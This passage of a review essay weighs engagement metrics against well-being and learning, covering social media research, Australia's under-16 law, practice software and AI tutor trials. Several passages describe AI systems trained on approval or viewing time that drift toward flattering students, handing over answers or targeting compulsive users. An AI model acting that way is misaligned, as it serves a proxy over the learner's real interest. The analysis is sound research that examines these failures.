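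In South Korea, *Association between Smartphone Addiction and Suicide* likewise linked a high risk of smartphone addiction to suicidal thoughts and attempts. These were significantly more likely among adolescents who strongly agreed that their phone use caused trouble with their family or severe conflicts with friends and others.

Counting fights with parents as a sign of addiction weakens this research, because such fights are distressing whatever they are about. The questionnaire therefore partly measures distress, so it will correlate with other measures of distress. Zhang and colleagues also surveyed everyone only once, so the distress may have come before the problematic internet use. Insomnia had almost the same association with suicidal thoughts as problematic internet use did, and it could result from either the thoughts or the internet use.

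Still, the two sets of findings can be reconciled. In a hypothetical population, one teenager in ten uses social media compulsively. The compulsive users average 4 hours a day and everyone else averages 2.5, with a standard deviation of 2 hours in each group. Compulsive users are 0.5 SD more distressed than the others, and within each group, hours are unrelated to distress. Across the whole population, the correlation between hours and distress would be only about 0.03. A researcher who recorded only hours would conclude that social media hardly matters, even though a tenth of its users were considerably more distressed than the rest.

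A system trained to increase viewing time has the same limitation. Suppose one change to the ranking adds a minute a day to everyone's use, while another adds ten minutes a day only for the tenth of users who watch compulsively. Both raise average use by one minute, so a firm that looks only at minutes has no reason to prefer the first. If compulsive users are also easier to keep watching, as the word "compulsive" suggests, training will tend to produce changes of the second kind.

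Simply rewarding fewer minutes wouldn't solve the problem, because it would penalize a two-hour call with a grandmother abroad as heavily as two hours of scrolling that the user had tried to stop. To tell them apart, the firm would need evidence about whether teenagers can control their use and whether it displaces other activities, such as repeated failed attempts to keep within a limit, use in the middle of the night, or what teenagers say when asked.

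### What young people get from social media

DSIT's interviews describe in detail what teenagers would lose. They use the platforms to keep up with friends outside school, and one parent said their child's friends planned the whole weekend in Snapchat groups. Some make short films or look for ideas for their hobbies. Many revise for exams using explanations and worked examples on YouTube, TikTok and Instagram, and losing TikTok disrupted some participants' revision.

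Young people also use feeds to change their mood. A 14-year-old watched funny videos on TikTok when upset and felt better. A 15-year-old enjoyed a session but later felt bad about the wasted time. Both would appear in a log as satisfied viewers. Participants often described scrolling for relief as more compulsive and harder to stop than watching for fun, so the users who most want comfort may also be the least able to stop once they have had it.

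Isolated young people have more to gain from contact online. *EmoTrack* (2026), a paper on an app that helps people reflect on their online behaviour, cites research in which positive socializing online helps stressed and lonely teenagers stay in touch with others and develop social skills, especially LGBTQ+ teenagers who find it hard to talk about themselves face to face. The paper mentions this in passing and gives no effect size. The claim is plausible because such a teenager may have nobody nearby to talk to. Her gains would barely change an average taken over all teenagers.

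The evidence that moderate users do better than very light ones is mixed. In *Trajectories of Screen Time across Adolescence*, moderate users were less likely than low users to have anxiety at 20, but reported more aggression and more use of tobacco and cannabis. Perhaps sociable teenagers spend more time on screens, worry less and go to more parties. Some low users may already have been isolated, and more screen time wouldn't necessarily help them.

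Much of this benefit comes from messages and group chats, which would work just as well without a recommended feed. But a good recommendation can show a teenager a video about a hobby or revision that she wouldn't have known to search for.

### Early results from Australia

Since 10 December 2025, Australian law has required platforms including TikTok, Instagram, Snapchat and YouTube to take reasonable steps to prevent under-16s from having accounts. The country's online safety regulator surveyed 803 children aged 10 to 15 shortly before the law took effect and again about three months afterwards. eSafety Commissioner's *Early days, early insights* (2026) reports the changes:

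| Measure | Before | After three months |
|---|---|---|
| Child has an account on a restricted platform | 52.4% | 42.1% |
| Child agrees that most children their age use social media | 85.1% | 74.0% |
| Child agrees that those without it are missing out | 43.3% | 36.3% |
| Parent unaware that the child had used it in the past four weeks | 23.3% | 33.3% |

Children's sleep, self-esteem, distress and well-being didn't change. About two-thirds of the children said the law had no effect on them, while 19.9% reported a negative effect and 11.5% a positive one. Beforehand, 43.8% had expected a negative effect.

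The law had hardly reduced children's use of social media. The Next Web's *Most Australian teens are still on social media* puts the fall at only five percentage points. The most common reason children gave for still having an account was that the platform had never asked them to confirm their age. Boys used social media less often than before, but girls used it just as often. Children also used messaging services and online games more often.

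Access changed so little that the survey had almost no chance of detecting an effect on well-being. The share of children with accounts fell by about 10 percentage points. If a child's two well-being scores correlate at 0.6, a sample of 803 could detect only an average change above about 0.08 SD at the regulator's strict significance threshold. To produce a change that large, the children who lost their accounts would have had to improve by about 0.8 SD each, far more than we would expect from any trial. The regulator itself considers it too early to judge the policy. The survey also had no comparison group of children outside the law, and its timing affected at least one result, since children did more homework in March than at the start of the summer holidays.

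A separate study in the *BMJ*, *Assessing early effects of Australia's Social Media Minimum Age Act* (Barnes, Hall and colleagues, 2026), did include older teenagers, following 408 adolescents aged 12 to 17 over the same three months. More than 85% of the under-16s were still using restricted platforms, according to the University of Newcastle's *Australia's social media age restrictions show limited early impact, new research finds* (2026). This is well above the regulator's 42% because it counts all use, including use without one's own account, and leaves out children aged 10 and 11. Xinhua's *Australia's social media ban for under-16s shows limited early impact* (2026) reports that 15–19% had used a fake account and 9–29% had used someone else's.

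Daily use held steady among 12- and 13-year-olds, fell slightly among 14- and 15-year-olds and rose among those over 16. If use among the younger teenagers would otherwise have risen too, the law reduced it by more than the raw change in use. But with only 408 participants split into three age groups, this is little more than a guess, and use in the oldest group may have risen because they were reaching a more sociable age.

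### From the amount of use to the ranking

All these studies compare more social media use with less. A person who deactivates Instagram loses the ranked feed, but also the group chat, the photographs, the insults in the comments and the habit of checking her phone. The measured effect combines all these losses, so the studies can't isolate how much the ranking contributed.

The harm from ranking can also be greater than the benefit of quitting. Suppose the ranking makes a teenager 0.10 SD worse off and contact with her friends makes her 0.06 SD better off. Quitting would then improve her well-being by 0.04 SD, about as much as in the Instagram trial. Keeping the app with a harmless ranking would improve it by 0.10 SD. The reverse is equally possible. If her unhappiness comes from seeing photographs of parties she wasn't invited to, she will see them in a chronological feed too, and quitting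 will help her more than any new ranking.

Cunningham and colleagues describe roughly chronological feeds that cut time on Facebook by 20% and on Instagram by 10%. If the benefit of using a platform less is proportional to the time saved, those reductions would yield benefits of about 0.012 SD on Facebook and 0.004 SD on Instagram. A trial would need roughly 110,000 people in each group to detect even the larger benefit. So if ranking harmed people only by keeping them online longer, the average harm to adults over a few weeks would be tiny.

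Ranking also decides what people see during that time, though, and the deactivation trials provide no evidence about the effects of this. The audits of TikTok found that stopping at a few sad videos can fill a feed with more of them, and an hour of those may affect a depressed 14-year-old quite differently from an hour of football. The assumption that effects are proportional to time spent is also least believable for compulsive users, whose last hour of the night probably harms them more than their first of the afternoon. The evidence therefore gives little support to the claim that engagement ranking seriously harms the average young person, but it can't rule out serious harm to a minority.

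Australia's new social media law may provide an unplanned, partial test of whether personalized feeds harm children. As Geraghty and Goldstein (2026) point out in *New Australian Law Restricts Social Media for Kids. Is It Working?*, a 14-year-old without an account can still watch YouTube, but YouTube can't use an account history to personalize the feed. Some children will lose their personalized feed but watch for about as long as before. The regulator plans to collect tracking data from children's phones, so its researchers could compare these children with others who watch just as much through an account. Any difference between the two groups would then have more to do with personalization than with time spent watching.

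Even this comparison would leave some doubt. Children who keep an account despite the law may be more determined, or more dependent, than those who give it up. A feed for anonymous viewers may also still favour whatever holds most viewers' attention, so the comparison would test the effect of tailoring a feed to the individual child, not the effect of using engagement as a target. The British government announced its own ban for under-16s in June 2026, which will offer another chance to study the question. Manchester Metropolitan University's *Impact of under-16 social media restrictions on children's mental health* (2026) describes a planned study of the restrictions that will draw on two decades of data. The researchers could record from the outset which children still have a personalized feed, as well as how long they spend online.

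## Practice software: when time on the program produces learning

The case for counting engagement is stronger for practice software than for social media, where time spent is weak evidence of whether a teenager is better off. A student who never does the exercises can't learn from them. Korbey (2025) writes that research confirms practice is essential to becoming proficient in maths, but that educators think most American students get too little of it. Few students make up the shortfall by choice. *Intelligent Tutors Beyond K-12* (Gupta and MacLellan, 2025) reports that when a technical college offered its algebra students an optional tutoring program, 85% of them never used it.

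Practice may help weak students as much as strong ones. *Mathematics Matters or Maybe Not* (2025) analysed more than 612,000 student interactions with online chemistry courseware at two-year colleges. Students with a poor background in maths started out knowing less but learned at nearly the same rate as the others. If the same is true of schoolchildren, struggling pupils mainly need more practice, and software that gets them to practise more helps them.

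### From completed steps to mastery

A tutoring program divides a problem into steps, such as subtracting 7 from both sides of an equation. Each step requires a skill, and the program estimates the probability that the student has it. The best-known method, Bayesian Knowledge Tracing, uses four numbers: the current probability that she knows the skill (k), the chance that she slips up although she knows it (s), the chance that she guesses right although she doesn't (g), and the chance that she learns it from one more step (t). After a correct answer, the program calculates

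k′ = k(1 − s) ÷ [k(1 − s) + (1 − k)g]

next k = k′ + (1 − k′)t

If k starts at 0.30, with s = 0.1, g = 0.2 and t = 0.1, one correct answer raises it to 0.69, a second to 0.92 and a third to 0.98. Programs commonly move a student on at 0.95, so this student would move on after the third answer. The maths program ASSISTments has a simpler rule that would give the same result here. *The impacts of learning analytics and A/B testing research* explains that students practise a skill until they answer correctly three times in a row.

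Completed steps can also serve as a measure of engagement. *Brief but Impactful* (Borchers, Thomas and colleagues, 2026) used them to study 191 pupils at an American middle school who practised with the program MATHia while university students made video visits to help. Pupils completed steps 61% faster during a tutor's visit, or 30% faster once the researchers allowed for the length of visits. Most of the benefit came early in a visit, with a ten-minute visit raising the rate by 41% and a twenty-minute visit by 48%.

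The researchers also checked that completed steps track skill. As pupils completed more steps on the same skill, their error rate fell toward 20%, a widely accepted threshold for proficiency. This is a good reason to count steps rather than minutes, since a pupil can be logged in while doing nothing. But it doesn't show that a pupil who speeds up learns more. MATHia gives hints until the pupil solves the step, so every step ends up correct. The tutors who raised the rate most often spelled out the moves, such as subtracting 84 from both sides and then dividing by 3, which may have left the pupil with only the arithmetic. Borchers and colleagues also left out visits when the pupil did nothing in the program, which probably made the visits look more effective than they were.

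### Gaming the system and wheel-spinning

Some students exploit the program's help and feedback to get correct answers and move on without learning anything. Baker, Corbett and colleagues called this "gaming the system" in *Off-Task Behavior in the Cognitive Tutor Classroom*. A student may ask for hints until the program displays the answer, or try every option in turn. If working out a step takes 40 seconds and extracting the answer takes 10, a student who games the system completes four times as many steps per minute.

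Mastery estimates are harder to game, because they usually count only the first attempt and treat a request for help as a failure. But *Measuring the Impact of Student Gaming Behaviors on Learner Modeling* (2025) explains that gaming still "poisons" the data developers use to build the estimates, because it separates visible progress from learning. A program may also be unable to distinguish a student who couldn't do an exercise from one who didn't try.

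Between 10% and 40% of students game the system at least some of the time, according to *Why Students Engage in Gaming the System Behavior in Interactive Learning Environments*. *Off-Task Behavior in the Cognitive Tutor Classroom* reports that how often a student games correlates with her score on a later test as strongly as her prior knowledge does. *Effect of Gamification on Gamers* cites research in which gaming predicted lower state test scores and lower college enrolment, and was more closely associated with frustration than with general disengagement.

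In Education Next's *The 5 Percent Problem*, education adviser Laurence Holt describes a seventh-grader who probably gamed a program because she didn't understand the question. Asked to "isolate the variable" in an equation, she clicked each possible answer in turn. She told a visiting researcher that she didn't really know what the question meant, and the program had no way for her to look up "isolate". In another classroom, pupils avoided the explanatory videos because they lost points for watching them. Gaming may therefore be partly a symptom of not understanding, in which case its correlation with low scores overstates the harm it does by itself.

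Other students try but still don't learn the skill. Joseph Beck and Yue Gong named this "wheel-spinning" in a 2013 paper and defined it as failing to master a skill within a reasonable number of attempts, which they set at ten problems. In both ASSISTments and another program, Cognitive Tutor, they found that students who didn't master a skill quickly would probably never master it. A likely cause is that the student lacks earlier knowledge that the program requires but can't teach. Wheel-spinning and gaming overlap, since a student who keeps failing has good reason to look for shortcuts.

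The three-in-a-row rule identifies only some of these students. One who always has a 40% chance of answering correctly, and never improves, still has a 31% chance of getting three in a row somewhere in ten problems, and the program will then mark the skill as mastered. Otherwise, it will keep giving her exercises. By the time she reaches her thirtieth, a classmate who mastered the skill in four will have moved on. A developer who trains the software to increase exercises or minutes would count her as the better user, though she needs the program to stop and alert a teacher.

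### The 5 percent problem

Makers of practice software often publish impressive results for students who use it as recommended. Holt's article in Education Next lists gains of 0.26 SD for Khan Academy, 0.22 for i-Ready, 0.20 for DreamBox and 0.14 for IXL. However, only 4.7% of students in the Khan Academy study reached the recommended 30 minutes a week. The study covered 180,307 students, according to Overdeck Family Foundation's *Use of MAP Accelerator Associated with Better-Than-Projected Gains in MAP Growth Scores*, so the 0.26 SD gain comes from about 8,500 students. Even if the program caused all of that gain, the average effect across all students would be only 0.012 SD, assuming the rest gained nothing from it.

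Using the program probably didn't cause the whole gain, because the students who use it most differ from the others. In Washington, DC, the heaviest users of another program, Zearn, were more likely to come from high-income areas, though the Khan Academy study found no such pattern. Heavy users may also differ in motivation, which is harder to observe. In a hypothetical district, 10% of students are keen and gain 0.30 SD more than their classmates each year whatever software they have. If 30% of the keen students and 2% of the others use a program as recommended, those users, 4.8% of all students, will outgain the rest by about 0.17 SD even if the program has no effect. Comparing students with the same earlier test scores wouldn't necessarily remove this difference, because they can still differ in how keen they are.

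Khan Academy's own head of efficacy research, Bogdan Yamkovenko, accepts that simple comparisons of this kind are misleading. Yamkovenko's *Isolating the Impact of EdTech in Real-World Classrooms* explains how a newer study tries to avoid the problem. The study replaces the amount each student chose to practise with the average for the rest of her class, then compares classes taught by the same teacher in different years. A teacher could still have changed something else in the same year, but reading scores didn't rise with maths practice, which makes a general improvement in teaching less likely.

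The newer study, *Computer-assisted learning in the real world* (2026), followed more than 200,000 students. A class that practised for about 11 minutes a week gained 0.031 SD over one that didn't practise, and the projected gain at 30 minutes was 0.085 SD, a third of the earlier figure. High achievers gained most, partly because they practised more and got through more skills. This can be reconciled with the chemistry study, where weak and strong students learned at similar rates, because a struggling pupil may learn as much from each useful exercise as a strong one but complete fewer of them in an hour.

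### What happens when schools increase practice

In a randomized trial, keen students can't select themselves into the group that practises more. Oreopoulos, Gibbs and colleagues (2024), in *Teaching Teachers to Use Computer Assisted Learning Effectively*, gave weekly coaching on Khan Academy to half of 224 teachers in Arlington, Texas. Oreopoulos and Low (2026), in *One Click Away*, assigned whole grades in 18 Tennessee middle schools to use Khan Academy in remedial maths sessions, along with an AI tutor that students seldom consulted. Oreopoulos, Keyes-Krysakowski and Agarwal (2026), in *How In-School Supervised Ed-Tech Support Produces Massive Learning Gains*, studied 83 schools in India. All of them had Khan Academy, and some also received a full-time supervisor for it.

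| Trial | Weekly practice with support | Effect on maths scores |
|---|---|---|
| Arlington, grades 3–6 | 35 minutes | 0.12 to 0.17 SD |
| Arlington, grades 7–8 | 8 minutes | None detected |
| Tennessee, pupils below grade level | 30 minutes | About 0.06 SD a year |
| Uttar Pradesh, India | 47 minutes, against 7 without a supervisor | Almost 0.5 SD |

The Tennessee result is the most relevant to struggling learners. The effect is small, but the comparison pupils spent the same sessions on other remedial maths, so it measures how much better this practice was than the usual kind. The Arlington trial found no significant effect across all grades combined. The difference in results between its younger and older pupils fits the idea that dosage matters, but the researchers didn't assign dosage, and the groups also differed in age and timetable.

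Practice time alone can't explain these results. The Indian pupils practised for about 21 hours more than the comparison group over 31 weeks and gained roughly 0.02 SD per extra hour, three times the Tennessee rate. Their supervisors also fixed internet connections and matched the exercises to what teachers were covering. De Barros (2021) describes a trial in which students typically used practice software for 20 to 40 minutes a week and were only 0.01 SD ahead after six months.

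The Arlington data suggest that "level-ups" are a better measure than minutes. Khan Academy records a level-up when a student gets at least 70% on an exercise for the first time, or later raises her score to 100%. When Oreopoulos and colleagues compared students in the same class, minutes and level-ups each predicted higher test scores, but when they included both in the same analysis, only level-ups did. Students weren't randomly assigned to level up, so some of the association may reflect ability that earlier test scores missed. Still, the result is relevant to what teachers choose to reward, since some rewarded pupils with sweets for each level-up and others for reaching 90 minutes.

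Percentage increases in engagement can also mislead when pupils barely used the program to begin with. *Access is Not Enough* (Robinson, Gormley and colleagues, 2026) reports two trials in which some young children had a human tutor to keep them engaged with an AI reading program. The tutors raised the number of stories read per week by 71% and 80%, but reading scores didn't improve. In the more successful trial, the tutors added only 98 minutes of use in total. At the Tennessee rate for maths, that would produce a gain of about 0.01 SD, far too small for a trial of fewer than 200 children to detect. So the result doesn't show that reading more stories is useless. Among children without a tutor, those who never used the program tended to be lower achievers, who probably needed the practice most.

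### Reminders, streaks and points

A company that sells learning software directly to the public can't rely on a teacher to set aside time, so it sends reminders. In a 2020 paper, Kevin Yancey and Burr Settles described how the language app Duolingo chooses among them. Each day an algorithm picks one of several message templates for each user and receives a reward of 1 if the user completes a lesson within two hours, and 0 otherwise. It favours templates that have done better than others among users who could have received either, and gives lower scores to those a user has seen recently, because a repeated message loses its effect. The method raised daily active users by 0.5% and the retention of new users by 2%.

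A completed lesson is plainly an engagement target, but it is closer to learning than a click on the notification would be. The reward doesn't depend on what the lesson taught, so it is the same whether a user repeats an easy lesson or struggles through a new verb tense.

Streaks, which count consecutive days of use, have the same weakness. There is a good educational argument for them, since people generally remember more when they spread practice over many days than when they cram. In experiments published in 2023, Jackie Silverman and Alixandra Barasch found that people also treat keeping a recorded streak alive as a goal in itself. Whether the record showed an intact or a broken streak affected their willingness to continue, even when their past behaviour was the same. A learner can keep a streak alive by doing the easiest lesson available just before midnight. The experiments measured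 whether people continued but did not measure what they learned.

Duolingo's researchers reported in 2021 that people who completed its beginners' course in Spanish or French read and listened about as well as university students after four semesters. This shows that persistent users can learn a good deal from the app. But the result leaves out everyone who gave up, as do the figures for students who used maths software as much as recommended, and it can't show how much the streaks contributed.

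The evidence on gamification, the addition of game features such as points, badges and leaderboards to other activities, is more encouraging. In a 2020 meta-analysis, which pooled the results of earlier studies, Michael Sailer and Lisa Homner found average effects of 0.49 SD on learning, 0.36 on motivation and 0.25 on behaviour. Only the effect on learning held up when they restricted the analysis to the more rigorous studies. So game features can help people learn, but the average covers many designs and is weak evidence about any one of them. The pupils who avoided videos to protect their scores, for example, were using a program whose points discouraged them from seeking an explanation.

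### Choosing the next exercise

Software can also learn which exercise to give next. In reinforcement learning, an algorithm tries different actions in different situations and gradually favours those that lead to the most reward. Here the action is the next exercise and the situation is the student's record so far, but the developer has to decide what counts as reward. In this invented example, a pupil has half an hour:

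| Result of the session | Revising familiar material | Starting new material |
|---|---|---|
| Exercises completed | 30 | 10 |
| Correct answers | 28 | 6 |
| New skills learned | 0 | 1 |

An algorithm will choose revision if it is rewarded for completed exercises or correct answers, and new material if it is rewarded for new skills. If new material also makes the pupil more likely to quit, rewarding the algorithm for minutes or return visits will push it further toward revision. The problem is worst for struggling pupils, who get the fewest new exercises right and may be the quickest to give up.

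Shayan Doroudi, Vincent Aleven and Emma Brunskill reviewed attempts to order lessons this way in *Where's the Reward?* (2019). In more than half of the studies, the learned order significantly outperformed the order researchers compared it with. The method worked best when researchers constrained it with theories of how people learn. Without such constraints, an algorithm has to use limited data to find the best of a vast number of possible sequences.

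The timing of the reward matters too. In a 1972 experiment, the psychologist Richard Atkinson taught students German vocabulary. Some studied the words in random order, while for others a computer used a model of memory to choose the words they would benefit most from studying. The random-order group gave more correct answers during the lesson because they spent more time on words they already knew. On a test a week later, however, the other group remembered more than twice as many words. An algorithm rewarded for correct answers during the lesson would have chosen the random order.

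## AI tutors: student satisfaction against what students retain

Practice software chooses a student's next exercise, but a chatbot can also do the exercise for her. Suppose she asks for help with 3x + 7 = 22. One chatbot works through the equation and tells her x = 5, while another asks what she could do to both sides to get rid of the 7. The worked solution finishes her homework sooner, so she will probably like it better, but the question gives her practice in solving equations.

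Developers often train chatbots on ratings of single replies. Macina, Kapur and Sachan (2026), in *The Assistance Dilemma*, point out that this penalizes a tutor for withholding an answer, or for asking a question that helps only several turns later. Their title refers to a problem Kenneth Koedinger and Vincent Aleven described in 2007. A student who gets too little help stays stuck, but if the tutor helps so much that it does the work, the student learns nothing. Training on students' approval pushes a chatbot toward giving too much help, just as it encourages flattery.

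### Learning more and feeling it less

The psychologist Robert Bjork introduced the term "desirable difficulty" for a condition that makes practice slower or more error-prone but improves later memory, as in Atkinson's experiment with German vocabulary. *DIY productive failure* reports that students in a large biology course performed better when they tried problems before being taught how to solve them. But a difficulty is desirable only if the student can eventually overcome it, which rules out problems that leave a student wheel-spinning.

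Even students who benefit may not notice. In *Measuring actual learning versus feeling of learning*, Deslauriers, McCarty and colleagues (2019) studied 149 students in introductory physics courses at Harvard. Each student attended one polished lecture and one active session on different topics, with the topic for each form assigned at random. For each topic, both forms used the same handouts, problems and solutions. In the lecture, the instructor solved the problems while students filled in the answers. In the active session, students attempted each problem in small groups before they saw the solution.

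After each class, students rated how much they felt they had learned and took a 12-question test. Active teaching lowered these ratings by 0.56 SD but raised test scores by 0.46 SD. Deslauriers and colleagues think that students new to a subject take the extra effort as a sign of poor learning, while a fluent lecture makes the material seem easier than it is. An A/B test that compared students' ratings would need only about 50 people per group to reliably detect a difference of 0.56 SD, so a developer could quickly and confidently choose the lesson that taught less.

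It is unclear how general this is. In *Instructor facilitation mediates students' negative perceptions of active learning instruction*, 67.5% of students in classes with a lot of group activity felt they had learned a great deal, compared with 77% in classes with little. But *Active Versus Passive Learning in Large-Group Sessions in Medical School*, a randomized trial at a medical school, found that students felt they learned more from the active sessions, whatever their earlier grades. One possible reason is that medical students, who already have a degree, are better judges of their own learning. If so, ratings will be least reliable for beginners, including most children in most subjects.

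### The Turkish high-school trial

Bastani, Bastani and colleagues tested two chatbots on nearly a thousand pupils at a high school in Turkey (*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, 2024; published in *PNAS* in 2025). Dolan (2026) describes the procedure in *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*. In each of four 90-minute maths sessions, the teacher gave a lesson, the pupils practised with whatever help their group had, and then they took an exam on similar problems without help. Both the practice and the exam counted toward their grades.

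One group of pupils practised with textbooks and notes. A second used GPT Base, a plain chatbot much like ChatGPT. A third used GPT Tutor, which looked the same but had hidden instructions, designed by teachers, to give step-by-step hints instead of answers. The instructions also included the correct solutions. The table compares the chatbot groups with the textbook group.

| Practised with | Practice marks | Exam marks, without AI | Pupils' own impression |
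|---|---|---|---|
| GPT Base | 48% higher | 17% lower | Had learned just as much |
| GPT Tutor | 127% higher | No significant difference | Had done significantly better |

If the textbook group averaged 60 out of 100 on the exam, GPT Base users averaged about 50. Based on the chat logs, this was probably because most of them asked GPT Base for the answer and copied it, although it was right only 51% of the time.

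The guardrails prevented this harm, but the comparison doesn't show which guardrail mattered. GPT Tutor both had the correct answers and withheld them from pupils, so GPT Base users may have done worse partly because they copied faulty methods. Today's models make far fewer mistakes in school maths, which should reduce the harm from copying errors, but a pupil who copies a correct solution still misses the practice. GPT Tutor also more than doubled practice marks without any detectable gain in the exam, so a company that reported only how well pupils did while using its product could have advertised a large improvement.

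The pupils rated GPT Tutor above GPT Base, which matches the order of the exam results. But both groups overrated their chatbot compared with the textbook, and Knowledge at Wharton's *Without Guardrails, Generative AI Can Harm Education* reports that high achievers were too optimistic as well. Impressions like these could help a firm choose between two chatbots but would mislead a school deciding whether its pupils need one.

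The trial covered one subject at one school in 2023, when chatbots were still new to the pupils. Pupils took the exam at the end of each session, straight after practice, so it did not measure what they remembered weeks later.

### When an ordinary chatbot helps

A plain chatbot doesn't always harm learning. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay about it. Some could use any AI tool and the others none. Those allowed AI scored 0.28 SD higher on a test taken without it immediately afterwards, and 0.21 SD higher a week later. They also rated the work 11% more enjoyable, so satisfaction and learning rose together.

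The results may differ from the Turkish ones because the tasks were different. The Turkish pupils were practising a procedure, which a chatbot can carry out for them. The undergraduates were learning facts and concepts, which a chatbot can explain, and they asked for explanations more often than anything else.

Contractor and Reyes also found that the benefit faded for students who had the chatbot write for them. This fits the idea that effort matters, but only 9% of the AI users fell into that group. If half the participants had access to AI and 70% of those used it, that is about seven people, and they chose for themselves how to use it. An experiment by Shen and Tamkin, which Contractor and Reyes cite, gives firmer reason for caution. Software developers who used AI to learn an unfamiliar programming library scored substantially worse on a later test without it, so professional programmers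 can make the same mistake as the Turkish pupils.

### Tutors designed to teach

Gregory Kestin, Kelly Miller and colleagues at Harvard found that physics students learned more from an AI tutor than from active teaching in class. Kestin and Miller had both worked on the 2019 study, so they knew active teaching was a demanding comparison. The Harvard Gazette's *Professor tailored AI tutor to physics course engagement doubled* (2024) reports that engagement rose too. Students could choose how long to spend with the tutor, which makes it harder to tell how much they learned per minute.

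*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (LearnLM Team, Google and Eedi, 2025) reports a trial that Google and the British maths platform Eedi ran with 165 pupils aged 13 to 15. Pupils who got the first question of a unit wrong received either a pre-written hint or a chat with a tutor. The tutor was either a person or LearnLM, a Google model adapted for teaching, and a person checked every LearnLM message before it was sent.

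| Correct answers | Pre-written hint | Human tutor | Supervised LearnLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same question, second try | 65.4% | 91.2% | 93.0% |
| First question on the next topic | 56.2% | 60.7% | 66.2% |

Tutoring's lead over hints shrank from 26–28 percentage points on the repeated question to 5–10 on the next topic, so a developer who looked only at the repeated question would greatly overestimate the value of tutoring. LearnLM's lead over human tutors on the next topic is uncertain, with a plausible range from 1.4 points worse to 12.4 points better. The trial also doesn't show how LearnLM would perform without supervision, although the supervisors sent about three-quarters of its messages with at most a couple of characters changed.

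Of the messages that supervisors edited, 44% needed a change of pace, usually because LearnLM kept asking questions after the pupil had run out of patience. One tutor described pupils who had found the answer and wanted to leave while the model was still asking them to explain it. So a pupil's annoyance is sometimes a reasonable response to bad teaching, and some pupils would stop using an AI tutor that ignored it completely.

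In *Tutor CoPilot* (2024), the AI advised human tutors and didn't talk to the students. Students whose tutors had this help were 4 percentage points more likely to master the topic of a lesson. The researchers roughly estimated that a full year of this help would raise scores on a standard test by 0.024 standard deviations, so even measuring mastery at the end of a lesson can overstate the benefit.

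The largest of these trials let university teachers design the AI. Li, Bray and colleagues (2026), in *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities*, recruited 55 classes with 7,200 students and randomly assigned each class to introduce its AI at once or wait a term. The teachers built practice tutors, coaches that responded with questions, and simulated clients for students to interview. Scores in supervised exams without AI rose by 0.26 SD when comparing class averages and by 0.32 SD when comparing individual students. These estimates are imprecise, and the class-level result is compatible with effects from 0.02 to 0.51 SD. Li and colleagues also decided only after the trial had begun to exclude classes whose exams couldn't rule out AI use. The exclusion was sensible, because AI use during exams would have hidden what students had learned.

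Neither engagement nor course ratings changed detectably, and the estimates for both were slightly negative. A university that judged the AI by attendance, time online or course evaluations would have found no reason to keep it. But when the researchers asked students directly about the AI, sixteen times as many said it had improved their experience as said it had made it worse. About 41% of students answered, and those who liked the AI may have been more willing to reply. Apparent satisfaction therefore depends a good deal on what students are asked and which of them answer.

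These tutors differed from the plain chatbot in Turkey in several ways. Most of the teachers in the university trial required students to try a problem and explain their reasoning before they got an answer. Eedi gave LearnLM the question, the pupil's wrong answer and an explanation of the likely misunderstanding. People who knew the course or the pupils could correct the AI when it taught badly. Withholding answers plausibly produced much of the benefit, but none of the trials isolates its effect, and Li and colleagues had too few classes to compare designs.

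### Which students benefit

Weaker students may use the same tutor differently. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Students Engage Alike*, analysed the logs of a tutor available to 11,406 students in 200 classes at ten universities and colleges. They sorted 113,255 conversations into four types by length, wording and timing:

| Type of conversation | Share of all | At highly selective institutions | At other institutions |
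|---|---|---|---|
| Deep: long, with many questions about why or how | 14.0% | 19.4% | 12.4% |
| Routine: short, mostly early in the term | 44.5% | 58.9% | 40.4% |
| Exam-driven: short, near the end of term | 31.2% | 10.7% | 37.0% |
| Shallow: pasted questions and requests for answers | 10.4% | About 11% | About 10% |

Students at selective institutions were no more likely to use the tutor than students at less selective ones, and they didn't use it more often, so a count of conversations would have shown no gap. The two groups differed in how they used it. Shallow use was about equally common in both, which is evidence against the idea that students at less selective institutions mainly copy answers. But those students were more likely to turn to the tutor just before exams, perhaps because they had less time or support earlier in the term.

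Shallow use also tended to persist. A student's next conversation was shallow 47% of the time after a shallow one, compared with 7% after a deep one. The tutor could be encouraging the habit, or these students could already be lost. The data can't distinguish these explanations, because Chen and colleagues had no course grades or information about individual students' backgrounds. They also picked the institutions and classes that used the tutor most.

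Chen and colleagues cite a study by Russell and colleagues that did include grades. In an introductory chemistry course, strong students used an AI tutor selectively, while weak students tended to ask it for help before trying a problem themselves. If that is common, the students who most need practice will get the least from a tutor that answers on request. But some of them may ask early because they don't know how to begin, and they still wouldn't know if the tutor refused to help.

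The evidence on struggling learners is limited. The Harvard and 19-university trials involved university students. Eedi's pupils got help only after a mistake, so the trial covers pupils stuck on a question, but not specifically those who have been behind for years. Tutor CoPilot served students from underserved communities, but through a human tutor. In the Tennessee trial of remedial maths, pupils seldom used their AI tutor. *Unlocking potential in underachieving learners* found that AI mentoring could help disadvantaged students manage their own learning when it was designed not to supply answers. This is encouraging, but it isn't a gain in maths or reading.

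Research on adults is mixed. Contractor and Reyes mention one study in which people with less education kept some of their gains after losing access to AI, and another in which a drafting assistant helped senior patent lawyers, but not junior ones, do better work later without it. An average gain among university students may not apply to a 12-year-old who reads two years below her grade.

### Rewarding what the student does next

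A developer can replace the student's approval with a measure of her success. Scarlatos, Baraniuk and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM-based Tutors to Improve Student Learning Outcomes in Dialogues*, collected several possible replies to the same student and scored each one:

score = λ × (probability that the student's next answer is correct) + (1 − λ) × (teaching quality)

Scarlatos and colleagues used two models to score tutor replies. One predicted the student's next answer, and the other, GPT-4o, rated teaching quality on criteria such as accuracy, useful hints and not giving away the answer. The researchers combined the two scores using a weight λ, normally 0.5, and then trained a small open model to prefer the higher-scoring reply in each pair.

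The quality term is necessary because the easiest way to get a correct answer is to ask an easy question. Suppose asking "What is 22 − 7?" has a 95% chance of getting a correct answer but a teaching quality rating of only 0.40, while asking the pupil to choose the next step has a 65% chance and a rating of 0.95. At λ = 0.5, the harder question scores higher, 0.80 to 0.675. At λ = 0.8, the easy one scores higher, 0.84 to 0.71.

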